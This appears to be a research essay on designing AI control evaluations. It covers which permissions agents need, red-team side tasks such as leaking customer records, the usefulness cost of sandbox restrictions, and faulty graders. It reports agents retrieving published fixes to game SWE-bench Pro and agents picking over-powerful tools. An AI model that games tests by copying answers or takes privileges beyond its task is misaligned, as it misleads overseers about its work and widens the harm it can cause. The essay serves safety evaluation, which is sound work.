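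A badly built attack can also determine the usefulness result in advance, by making the user's task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises an AgentDojo case in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instructions have replaced the bill's details, so no agent could pay it, with or without a defence.

The choice of tasks can also hide how much a restriction disrupts legitimate work. Houlamy and colleagues leave out tasks that need privileged services because their grading environment cannot support them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a blue team that used the remaining tasks to test a ban on administrator rights would miss the work the ban is most likely to disrupt.

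### Listing what each task and each harm needs

Evaluators can predict most empty results before running anything by listing the permissions that each main task and each side task needs and looking for overlaps. The table does this for an invented billing company with four main tasks, three harms and five permissions: reading the customer database, editing the billing code, using the web, releasing code to customers and managing backups. Each cell gives the permissions that the task and the harm share.

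| Main task | Leak customer records (database, web) | Make the live program undercharge (code, release) | Destroy the backups (backups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a rounding fault and release the fix (code, release) | None | Code, release | None |
| Add exchange rates from a bank's website (code, web) | Web | Code | None |
| Count the customers who pay late (database) | Database | None | None |
| Check addresses on a postal website (database, web) | Database, web | None | None |

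No main task needs permission to delete backups, so removing that permission prevents the agent from destroying them and doesn't affect the main tasks. A blue team should remove it, but the evaluators would learn nothing more about this harm by running the agent. They can drop the harm from the runs, or add a main task that needs the same permission, such as deleting expired backups.

Five of the twelve pairs have an overlap, and these are the ones to keep. If the blue team must choose one restriction set for all four tasks, it can stop the leak by removing either web access or database access, and each choice makes two tasks impossible. It can stop the undercharging by removing the release permission, which makes one task impossible, or code editing, which makes two impossible. Evaluators can therefore measure how much useful work each option loses.

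A blue team that can set permissions separately for each task does better. It can give the exchange-rate task only code and web access. The agent then can't cause the leak, because it can't read the database, or the undercharging, because it can't release code. A partial overlap therefore tests whether the blue team can identify the permission that the harm needs and the task doesn't. In two pairs, the task needs every permission that the harm needs, so no choice among these five permissions can allow the rounding fix and prevent the undercharging, or allow the address check and prevent the leak.

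Finer permissions sometimes help with such pairs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment. The planted instructions are to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so only a rule that specifies the payment and its recipient can allow one and block the other. In the billing example, the blue team could limit the address check to the postal website, which would stop a leak to any other server.

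### Finding out what a task needs

The overlaps are only as reliable as the lists they are based on. A record of what an agent used in an unrestricted run is a poor substitute for those lists, because the agent may have used more than it needed. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) record separately which tools an agent can see, which actions the environment permits and what authority the agent exercises. They compare the authority exercised with a limit they set in advance for each task.

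Removing an action or permission and repeating the task gives better evidence of whether the task needs it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the actions in "skills", reusable bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent. It replays a task without the action and checks whether the agent still carries out the core steps and meets the user's goal. Evaluators could test each permission in the same way, although an agent might fail a single replay by chance.

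*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services to measure how often a task has more than one minimal sufficient set of permissions. This was true of 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, and the alternative sets always authorised different operations. Microsoft's scale of permission levels does little to show which set is safer, since Microsoft assigns the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and one that reaches 11.

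When tasks and harms can each have several sufficient sets, permissions can allow a main task *m* and prevent a side task *h* if and only if

some sufficient set for *m* contains no sufficient set for *h*

The blue team can then grant exactly that set. Overlooking a set of permissions that is enough to cause the harm can reverse the result. The billing table assumes that the agent must release its own code to undercharge anyone. If a colleague routinely releases whatever the agent writes, permission to edit code is enough to cause the harm, and the blue team can no longer use permissions to allow the exchange-rate task while preventing the harm.

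The access an agent needs can also grow during a task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a fault. At first it seems to need only the fault report, but after reading the report it needs the source code, and then it has to run the code to reproduce the fault. The evaluators' list should therefore cover the whole task, including needs that the opening request doesn't reveal.

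### Whether to bar restrictions that decide the test

Evaluators could forbid the blue team from using any restriction that makes a side task impossible. Otherwise, the blue team can win by removing one permission, which leaves the red team with nothing to do. A perfect score won that way gives no information about the monitor, because the monitor is never tested on an attack that could succeed.

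The blue team may also fit its restrictions to the test. If it knows that the red team will attempt only the three harms in the table, it can block those three and ignore everything else, even though a real agent could attempt others.

A ban could rule out restrictions that may be right for a real deployment. If an agent that counts late payers has no use for the web, an operator should not give it web access, and a test that requires the blue team to grant it would measure a worse deployment than anyone should build. The ban would forbid exactly the restrictions that follow from the principle of least privilege. In AgentDojo, the task's tools are insufficient for the attack in 83% of cases, and in all of them a ban would remove the simplest protection, which is to give the agent only those tools.

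The better rule depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they want to compare monitors, they can fix the permissions at a level where the side task is possible. If they want to judge a deployment, they should allow any restriction that the operator could use in practice. When a restriction makes a harm impossible, they should record that as a conclusion from the permission lists. They can then confirm with a few probes that the restriction works and spend the remaining runs on harms that are still possible.

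Two precautions make it harder for the blue team to win by definition. Evaluators can define a side task by its outcome, such as "customer records reach an outside server", so the red team can look for another route when its usual tool is missing. They can also tell the blue team which kinds of harm to expect but withhold the specific side tasks until it has chosen its restrictions.

The overlapping pairs alone are not a fair sample of real work. Seven of the twelve pairs in the billing table have no overlap, and in all seven, permission limits can prevent the harm without interfering with the task. An average over the other five would understate the value of those limits, so the evaluators should report how many pairs they dropped and how common such cases are in the deployment.

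### Over-grant and under-grant rates

Once the evaluators have a list of needed permissions for each task, they can score the blue team's choices without running an agent. Let *P* be the set of all permissions, *N*ᵢ the set that task *i* needs and *G*ᵢ the set that the blue team grants. Adding over all tasks,

over-grant rate = Σ |*G*ᵢ \ *N*ᵢ| / Σ |*P* \ *N*ᵢ|

under-grant rate = Σ |*N*ᵢ \ *G*ᵢ| / Σ |*N*ᵢ|

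The backslash means "but not in", so the over-grant rate is the share of unneeded permissions that the blue team grants. The under-grant rate is the share of needed permissions that it refuses. Suppose a task needs 3 of 15 permissions, and the blue team grants 2 of those 3 and 1 of the other 12. The over-grant rate is 1/12, or about 8%, and the under-grant rate is 1/3.

Both rates can also be calculated per task, as the share of tasks with at least one error. The difference matters most for under-grants, since one missing permission can stop a whole task. If the blue team refuses each needed permission with an independent probability of 8%, a task that needs three of them has a 22% chance of missing at least one. When Sharma and colleagues tested existing defences on AgentDojo tasks, a defence called CaMeL allowed 70% of the required tool calls in an average task, but it allowed every required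 call in only 37 of 92 tasks.

Neither rate is useful alone, as with a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents write their own file permissions and are scored on the sufficiency and tightness of the result. According to Tu and Tu, frontier models made both errors on AuthBench, withholding access a task needs and granting access it doesn't. A blue team that has a model write its restrictions should therefore not assume that every mistake will be too restrictive.

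Evaluators may also want to weight dangerous excess permissions more heavily than trivial ones. Sharma and colleagues give each unneeded tool call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether someone can undo its effect and whether it affects other people or money. They calculate the weighted share of unneeded calls that a defence allows. An allowlist of tool names, built from the known solution to each task, permits every required call but also 35.5% of the unneeded calls by weight. It leaves 99 of 609 attacks possible.

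Those weights are a matter of judgement, so the researchers repeated the calculation with five other weightings. The ranking of the defences stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of at least 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The scores changed much more. For example, Claude Code's auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls under the standard weights and 54% when every call counted equally. Evaluators can use such weights to compare restriction sets, but a weighted score of 30% does not mean 30% of the danger remains.

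### Noyan's test of permissions chosen for each task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that chooses an agent's permissions from the wording of each task. It used 600 synthetic office tasks for TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks from a company policy without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, usually two to four of the 15.

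Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Reading a database counts 3, for example, and reading a file that the user has uploaded counts 1. With four permissions at 3, eight at 2 and three at 1, an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Noyan compared this baseline with role limits and a classifier. Role limits give every agent in a department the same permissions, whatever its task. The classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, uses the task description to give each permission a confidence score. It grants those above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and held out the other 100 for the test.

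| Permissions granted | Exposure removed, of 31 | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits only | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Task-based restrictions removed about three times as much exposure as department-based ones. This is plausible, because a department's list has to cover everything that anyone in it might do. But under the task-based restrictions, nearly a quarter of the tasks lacked something they needed.

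The last two rows show why exposure removed means little on its own. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the share removed from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the whole increase came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Because every refusal raises the score, refusing all 15 permissions would score 100% while blocking every task that needs any of them.

Noyan's figures also imply a maximum score for an error-free system. With the classifier alone, the average task still had 4.89 points of exposure, of which 0.53 came from over-grants. The other 4.36 points came from permissions the task needed, so a perfect choice of permissions could remove at most 26.64 of the 31 points, or 86%. A system that removed 95% on the same tasks would have to refuse some needed permissions.

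The baseline also matters, because few companies would deliberately give every agent all 15 permissions, and any restriction looks impressive compared with that. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under role limits, which is still a large reduction.

### The trade-off across thresholds

Unlike a fixed allowlist, a classifier that chooses permissions has a threshold. Noyan recorded the classifier's confidence scores once and applied six sets of thresholds to them, then did the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples. The over-grant columns below show the average weight of unneeded permissions granted per task.

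| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | Small classifier: over-grants | Small classifier: tasks missing a permission | Haiku: over-grants | Haiku: tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 22% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
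| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

This resembles the trade-off in a monitor's ROC curve. Lower thresholds give fewer under-grants and more over-grants, and the blue team can choose a setting after seeing the results. The small classifier has fewer over-grants if the blue team can tolerate about a fifth of tasks missing a permission. Haiku is better if the limit is 15%, which the small classifier never reached. Below about 11%, small improvements add many over-grants. Haiku's loosest setting saved one more task in a hundred but more than doubled the over-grants.

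Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a model would be practical to use if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and at least 90% of grants were needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting of either model met both conditions. In a hypothetical variant of the small classifier, a fixed allowlist decided the permission to send email outside the company. This reduced the share of tasks lacking a needed permission from 21% to 18%, which suggests that some permissions are easier to settle by rule than by prediction.

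The comparison with a monitor is limited because settings with three thresholds, like allowlists, can't all be ranked from strict to loose. For example, thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 are stricter than a uniform 0.5 for dangerous permissions but looser for minor ones.

More importantly, a monitor's detection rate counts attacks, while Noyan's over-grants count permissions that a label marks as unneeded. Some of those permissions might be harmless, and others might complete a dangerous combination. In the billing example, an agent needs both the database and the web to leak customer records, but a sum of weights gives each permission the same value whether or not the agent holds the other. Noyan's full design adds a layer that forbids certain combinations, but that layer changed nothing when the classifier was working normally.

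### How far Noyan's results reach

No agent carried out any of the tasks. An agent without a permission might have found another way, asked for access or completed most of the task, so the 23% does not measure how often tasks would fail. The over-grants also do not measure how often attacks would succeed, since every task was legitimate and there was no red team. The permissions might also overlap in practice. TechCorp's list treats running code and making web requests as separate permissions, but withholding web requests protects little if the code the agent runs can connect to the network.

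The company is invented, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have learned patterns specific to them and do worse elsewhere. Noyan also reports that the first version of the role limits blocked a permission that a task needed in 46 cases. After Noyan revised the limits and the policy and regenerated the tasks, only three such cases remained. A company that wrote its limits without a test set would probably refuse needed permissions more often than the 2% in the table.

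The labels contain errors too. Noyan relabelled 60 tasks without seeing the model's answers and then reviewed the disagreements. After the review, the model's full list of permissions was right for 85% of the tasks, and most of its errors were omissions. Some of the 23 tasks counted as under-granted may therefore be labelling mistakes, and others may lack a permission that the labels omit. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% interval around 23% runs from about 16% to 32% even if every label is correct.

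A control evaluation could make fuller use of the same tasks by giving each one to an agent, providing stand-in services for the 15 permissions, and adding side tasks that overlap with the main ones. Noyan plans a test of this kind with deliberately deceptive models.

### How much unneeded permission agents have

Evidence suggests that real systems are not close to least privilege, which supports using Noyan's generous baseline. In their proposal for priced permissions, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test software) had more access than they needed.

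The 1% is the share of granted access that anyone used, and some of the unused access may be there for emergencies. The 99.8% includes workflows with even a small excess. Neither figure measures how much damage the extra access could do.

Parkinson and colleagues' own example better shows the scale for an agent. A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with an older, broad-scope type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access.

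Wu and colleagues looked at what agents' skills do rather than what access they have. Of 68,312 published skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one action that a user's request did not authorise or need. For example, when asked for a graph, one skill that tracks focused work also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects details of the user's computer. The same action can be legitimate in another task, so a list of forbidden actions would miss some of these cases. The 9.6% figure depends on automatically generated test requests, which may differ from what users actually ask for.

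Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios that each offer three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful. Any of the six can complete the task, so an agent that picks a more powerful tool does so by preference. Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test with eight models. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call works. Models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in between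 1.5% of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 63.4% (Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop).

The lowest figure is partly due to Claude giving up, since it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. Tool errors explain most of the problem for the two small Qwen models, which used a powerful tool in only 6.1% and 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time. Telling Qwen3-30B-A3B to prefer the least powerful tool, and labeling how powerful each tool was, cut its early use of powerful tools to 6.8%. But it still used one at some point in 67.5% of scenarios, often after trying each ordinary tool once.

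A blue team could remove all the powerful tools from ToolPrivBench without making any task impossible, because every task was designed to be solvable with ordinary tools. The benchmark is therefore good for measuring whether agents prefer powerful tools, but unsuitable for measuring how much a restriction reduces their ability to complete tasks. The results lend some support to the concern that an agent refused on one route may try a riskier one, although the errors in ToolPrivBench are temporary outages and a refused permission may not have the same effect.

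## Measuring the useful work that restrictions cost

Comparing permission lists identifies the tasks that a restriction set puts at risk, but evaluators have to run agents to find out how much work it costs. The basic method is to run the same agent on the same tasks with the restriction set in force and again without it. Let *S*(*p*) be the percentage of runs that complete the task under restriction set *p*, let *C*(*p*) be the average cost per task in dollars, and let 0 stand for the open environment. Davidovich and colleagues report two changes for each agent:

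Δ*S* = *S*(*p*) − *S*(0)

Δ*C* = 100 × (*C*(*p*) − *C*(0)) / *C*(0)

The change in success is in percentage points. The change in cost is a percentage of each agent's own cost without restrictions, because that cost ranged from about $13 for the cheapest agent in the study to about $316 for the most expensive on the full set of tasks.

Evaluators should report human interruptions as a third figure and keep all three separate, because their relative importance depends on the operator. A company that runs agents overnight may accept triple the cost if the work is finished by morning, while a programmer watching the agent may care most about how often it stops to ask.

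Earlier studies mostly measured one configuration each. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL, which enforces a fixed security policy, lowered the success rate by several points and had a 2.8-fold overhead in tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Progent, which enforces privilege rules on tool calls, largely preserved usefulness. *The Verifier Tax* measured a gate that blocks an action and makes the agent revise it. A blue team also needs to know how success and overhead change as it tightens the limits.

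### Twelve agents at three levels

Boundary-Bench was built to answer that question. Davidovich and colleagues used it with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. They paired each of twelve models with agent software, which passes the model's commands to the computer. Anthropic's models used Claude Code, OpenAI's used Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 used Grok Build, and the other four used Terminus-2. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for 9,612 runs in total.

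At the open level, the agent runs as root (the Linux administrator account) with full internet access and a writable disk. The middle level removes only root access. The strictest level also limits the network to the 205-domain allowlist, makes the disk read-only outside a small workspace, and closes the remaining ways to gain privileges.

| Model | Success, open | Success, no root | Success, strictest | Change in success, open to strictest (points) | Change in cost, open to strictest |
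|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | −11.2 | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | +33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | −12.3 | +34.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | −15.4 | +35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | −15.7 | +23.0% |
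| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | −16.5 | +34.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | +46.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | −17.6 | +30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21.4% |

At the strictest level, every pairing completed fewer tasks and spent more money, but a larger drop in success did not always come with a larger rise in cost. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and by far the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the largest drop in success and the smallest rise in cost, at 16%. That figure understates the added expense because Luna also completed a quarter fewer tasks, so its cost per completed task rose by about 55%.

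Most of the lost success came from removing root. Average success across the twelve pairings fell from 73.7% to 61.4% at the middle level, then to 59.4% at the strictest. The network and disk limits could reduce success by more than that second drop if applied alone. An ordinary Linux account usually can't change system folders, so making those folders read-only takes little more away from an agent that has already lost root. If the researchers had locked the disk first, the disk limit would probably have accounted for much of the loss. Evaluators who want to know how much each limit reduces success need to test it alone as well as in combination.

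Four pairings did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one. The strictest level permits nothing that the middle level forbids, so chance is the most likely explanation. The standard deviation of success across the three repetitions ranged from 0.5 to 4.8 points, and Davidovich and colleagues describe the differences between models as a spread rather than a ranking.

### Swapping the agent software

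The researchers ran Luna, which had the smallest rise in cost, and Grok 4.5, which had the largest, with both Codex and Grok Build to separate the effect of the model from that of its software.

| Model and software | Success, open | Success, strictest | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna with Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 25% | +16.0% |
| Luna with Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 | 26% | −20.2% |
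| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 9% | +167.3% |
| Grok 4.5 with Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | 13.9 | 18% | +98.3% |

Both models did worse with the other company's software at every level. The same restrictions lowered Grok 4.5's score by about twice as many points with Codex as with Grok Build. A usefulness score therefore describes a model together with its software, and a blue team that changes either one has to measure usefulness again.

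Luna's results show how a weak starting point can make a restriction look mild. Luna lost half as many points with Grok Build as with Codex, but it had fewer successes to lose, and it lost almost the same share of them. Its cost also fell, but an operator shouldn't count that as a saving when three-quarters of the tasks fail.

The choice of software can affect an agent's useful work as much as a restriction does, even when both barely change the main score. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 82 unsolved problems in theoretical science. With Claude Code, turning off web access reduced the number of problems with substantive partial progress from 68 to 59, but the number solved stayed at 5. Evaluators who recorded only complete solutions would have concluded that web access made no difference. With web access off, switching the software from OpenCode to Claude Code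 also reduced the number with partial progress by 9, and the number solved fell from 7 to 5.

### How agents respond to refusals

Davidovich and colleagues counted refusals in runs with complete logs. At the strictest level, 675 of 2,051 such runs (33%) had at least one refusal. Network refusals recurred the most within a run. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, compared with 1.4 for privilege refusals, and one run had 171. An estimated 62% of network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked.

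Package installers retry automatically, so the model may not have chosen many of these repeats. Agents never repeated an attempt after an error that looked final, such as "read-only file system", so a clearer network error might save money, although the study didn't test one. The counts also matter to a blue team that wants a monitor to treat refused requests as suspicious, because these honest agents made thousands of them.

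On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About 59% of the added failures were timeouts, defined as runs that used at least 95% of the time allowed, and another 37% were wrong solutions submitted within the time limit. Agents rarely gave up, and the share of runs that stopped early hardly changed. Models that used Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the added failures with Codex were mostly wrong solutions.

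Some of the timeouts might have become successes with a longer limit, at a higher cost, so part of the loss depends on the time limit the evaluators chose. A wrong solution can be worse for the operator than a timeout, because someone has to notice that it's wrong.

To find out what caused the extra cost, the researchers ran Luna with Codex 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The first task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler. With the restrictions, the success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost rose 2.9 times. The second was to build Caffe, an old machine-learning library, and use it on a standard set of images. On this task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost rose 3.0 times. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds. When the usual route was blocked, the agent rebuilt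 its tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Evaluators can identify, without running an agent, most of the tasks that restrictions will hinder. Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task, and Davidovich and colleagues replayed all 89 under the strictest level. Fifty still worked, and the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the restrictions for 32 of the other 39 tasks.

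| | Reference solution still works (50 tasks) | New solution needed (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, open | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, strictest | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Average cost, as a multiple of the open level | 1.14 | 2.59 |

The 32 tasks with broken reference solutions accounted for 83.5% of the added failures. These tasks weren't much harder than the others, since success rates in the open environment were similar. Replaying a solution requires no model, so a blue team with dozens of possible restriction sets could use replays to discard the most damaging ones, then run agents only on the rest. Replays are only a first filter, because an agent may solve a task differently from the reference solution.

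The same reasoning explains why some restrictions do not reduce useful work. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all of a coding agent's usual tools with a single tool that runs code. Success rates stayed within three percentage points of one another. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, cost changed by −24.6% to +14.4%, depending on the agent and the type of task, and the increase was not statistically significant. A tool that runs any code can read, edit and search files, so the agent could still do almost everything it could do before, and the restriction would offer little protection.

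### Tasks that become impossible

The remaining seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved within the limits of the strictest level. Six require the agent to put files in system folders that the restrictions make read-only. For example, one task tells the agent to install a program in a particular system folder. The seventh requires a file available only from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing website that is not on the allowlist.

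An agent that solved every task still possible under the restrictions would score 82/89, or 92.1%. Evaluators who don't know about this ceiling will blame the agent for failures that the restrictions made certain. The effect is large here because the seven impossible tasks were otherwise easy. Agents completed them in almost nine runs out of ten in the open environment, according to a calculation from the published averages. Excluding these tasks reduces the loss in success rate from 7.1–18.3 percentage points to 2.4–13.5.

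The impossible tasks distort the cost figures even more. Grok 4.5 spent about $1.28 on all seven in the open environment and $47.85 under the strictest level, where it had no permitted way to finish them. That difference accounts for 60% of its total cost increase, the largest in the study. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68%, compared with 167% overall. Excluding the seven tasks also reduces Luna's increase from 16% to 9%. An operator could avoid some of the expense of impossible tasks by telling the agent when to stop trying.

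Evaluators should report results with and without the impossible tasks. Results without them show how well agents work within the restrictions, but an operator who needs such tasks done would lose useful work. Some of that loss may be easy to avoid. For example, adding Hugging Face to the allowlist would make the seventh task possible, although it would also open another route out of the environment. Rewording some of the other six so that the agent can install its files in the workspace might do no harm.

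A solvability check also sets a low bar. One of the 82 "possible" tasks asks for a web server that people can update through Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The original solution creates a user account and runs a login service as root. The researchers' permitted solution, which few operators would expect an agent to find, involved writing a custom login server that accepts a user who has no account on the machine. Under the strictest level, 19.4% of the agents' runs succeeded, compared with 58.3% in the open environment.

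### Graders that fail under restrictions

A grader can mark correct work as wrong because the restrictions changed where the agent put it. One task asks for a copy of SQLite, a database program, that the agent can run by name. Under the strictest level, agents built it in their workspace and made it available to themselves, but the grader checked only where the root account would find programs, and none of the 36 runs passed. When the researchers had the grader check the workspace too, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% in the open environment. The restrictions therefore lowered the pass rate by about 17 points, but the original grader would have shown a drop of 97.

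Davidovich and colleagues found five graders with faults of this kind. They corrected each grader only by adding places where it would accept the agent's work, left its other checks unchanged, and used the same corrected version at every level. Without such rules, evaluators could repair graders until a favoured restriction looked harmless. The corrections added 36 successful runs, all on two of the five tasks. That is about 1.1 percentage points across all 3,204 runs at the strictest level, so grader faults explain only a small part of the overall loss.

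One of the unchanged tasks is a borderline case between a grader fault and lost work. It asks the agent to install a statistics package and use it to estimate some quantities. The estimates were correct in 34 of the 36 runs, but every agent installed the package where only its own script could find it, so every run failed the checks that open a new session. The failure would matter only if the user wanted to keep using the package, in which case they would have lost half of what they asked for.

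Graders can also be too lenient. Thirteen runs of the Hugging Face task, which was impossible, passed by submitting the expected number of tokens in the dataset. In at least one of these runs, the agent was refused access to the dataset, and the grader accepted its number without any evidence that it had counted anything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 17,861 coding tasks used for training in *Arctic-SWE* and found that a plausible but wrong fix earned full marks on 5,351 of them. Such lenient grading can hide lost usefulness, because an agent that turns to a worse solution under restrictions still passes.

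Some faults matter less because they affect the levels being compared about equally. The model providers' safety filters interfered with 98 Boundary-Bench runs, often on security-related tasks. Of these, 28 were in the open environment, 41 without root and 29 under the strictest level. These refusals lower a model's score, but they explain almost none of the difference between the open and strictest levels.

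### When a lower score means less cheating

A restriction can also lower the success rate by stopping the agent from looking up the answer. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro are especially prone to this problem because they ask an agent to make changes that programmers have already made to real software, and the finished code is often public.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding-agent company Cursor, Jain measured how restricting access changed benchmark scores. Jain first had another agent audit 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditing agent judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug was reported. Jain then reran the benchmark with that history removed and network access limited to package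 registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

A blue team that tested the same network rule might report that it reduced usefulness by 14 or 21 points. Most of that drop probably came from losing the ability to copy. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that honest work on these tasks needs little from the web beyond package registries. The comparison isn't conclusive, since newer models may also make more legitimate use of the web. Jain also warns that the size of the gap depends on the prompt.

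The audit counts copied answers, which isn't the same as measuring how many points the model would lose if it couldn't copy easily. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, copying contributed to about 55 of its 87 points. But its score fell by only 14 points in the rerun, when copying was harder, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Evaluators therefore have to rerun the tasks to estimate the loss.

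Others have found similar leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a separate repair of the benchmark. Blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 new passes are a reminder that some results change from one run to the next even when access doesn't. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a program from scratch, and an agent with internet access sometimes identified the program and downloaded its original source code.

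Flawed tasks also make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older, flawed benchmark, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Liu and colleagues found 1,233 training tasks whose tests required behaviour that the written request never mentioned. An agent may be able to pass such a task only by seeing the original fix, so blocking access to the fix could lower the score even when the agent's work was reasonable.

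To measure lost usefulness without this confusion, evaluators can block access to the answers in both conditions:

usefulness lost = *S*(answers blocked, otherwise open) − *S*(answers blocked, restrictions in force)

Evaluators can keep an agent from looking up a coding task's fix by removing later changes from the project's history and blocking the sites that host the fix. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark that hides the history and blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that these safeguards may not be comprehensive. Jain prefers tasks from private projects, whose answers aren't on the web, so the agent can use it normally.

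Blocking the whole internet doesn't work for every benchmark. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) turns internet access off for two SWE-bench benchmarks but leaves it on for an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench, whose tasks need it. Boundary-Bench's allowlist includes GitHub even at the strictest level. Copying from GitHub was therefore possible with or without the restrictions, so it probably explains little of the loss on that benchmark.

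### Human time

Boundary-Bench runs its agents without a person present, so it can't measure interruptions. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent provide some of the missing data. Users approved 93% of permission prompts, and sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84%, so in this case a restriction saved human effort.

The high approval rate doesn't show that the other prompts were a waste of time. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. A tired user answers faster, so the minutes spent on prompts can fall while the answers become less useful. Evaluators who count those minutes should also check whether people still refuse dangerous requests.

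Prompt counts also exclude interruptions that users start themselves. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they stopped the agent mid-task more often too. A restriction set that removes most prompts might therefore shift some of users' work from answering prompts to watching for mistakes.

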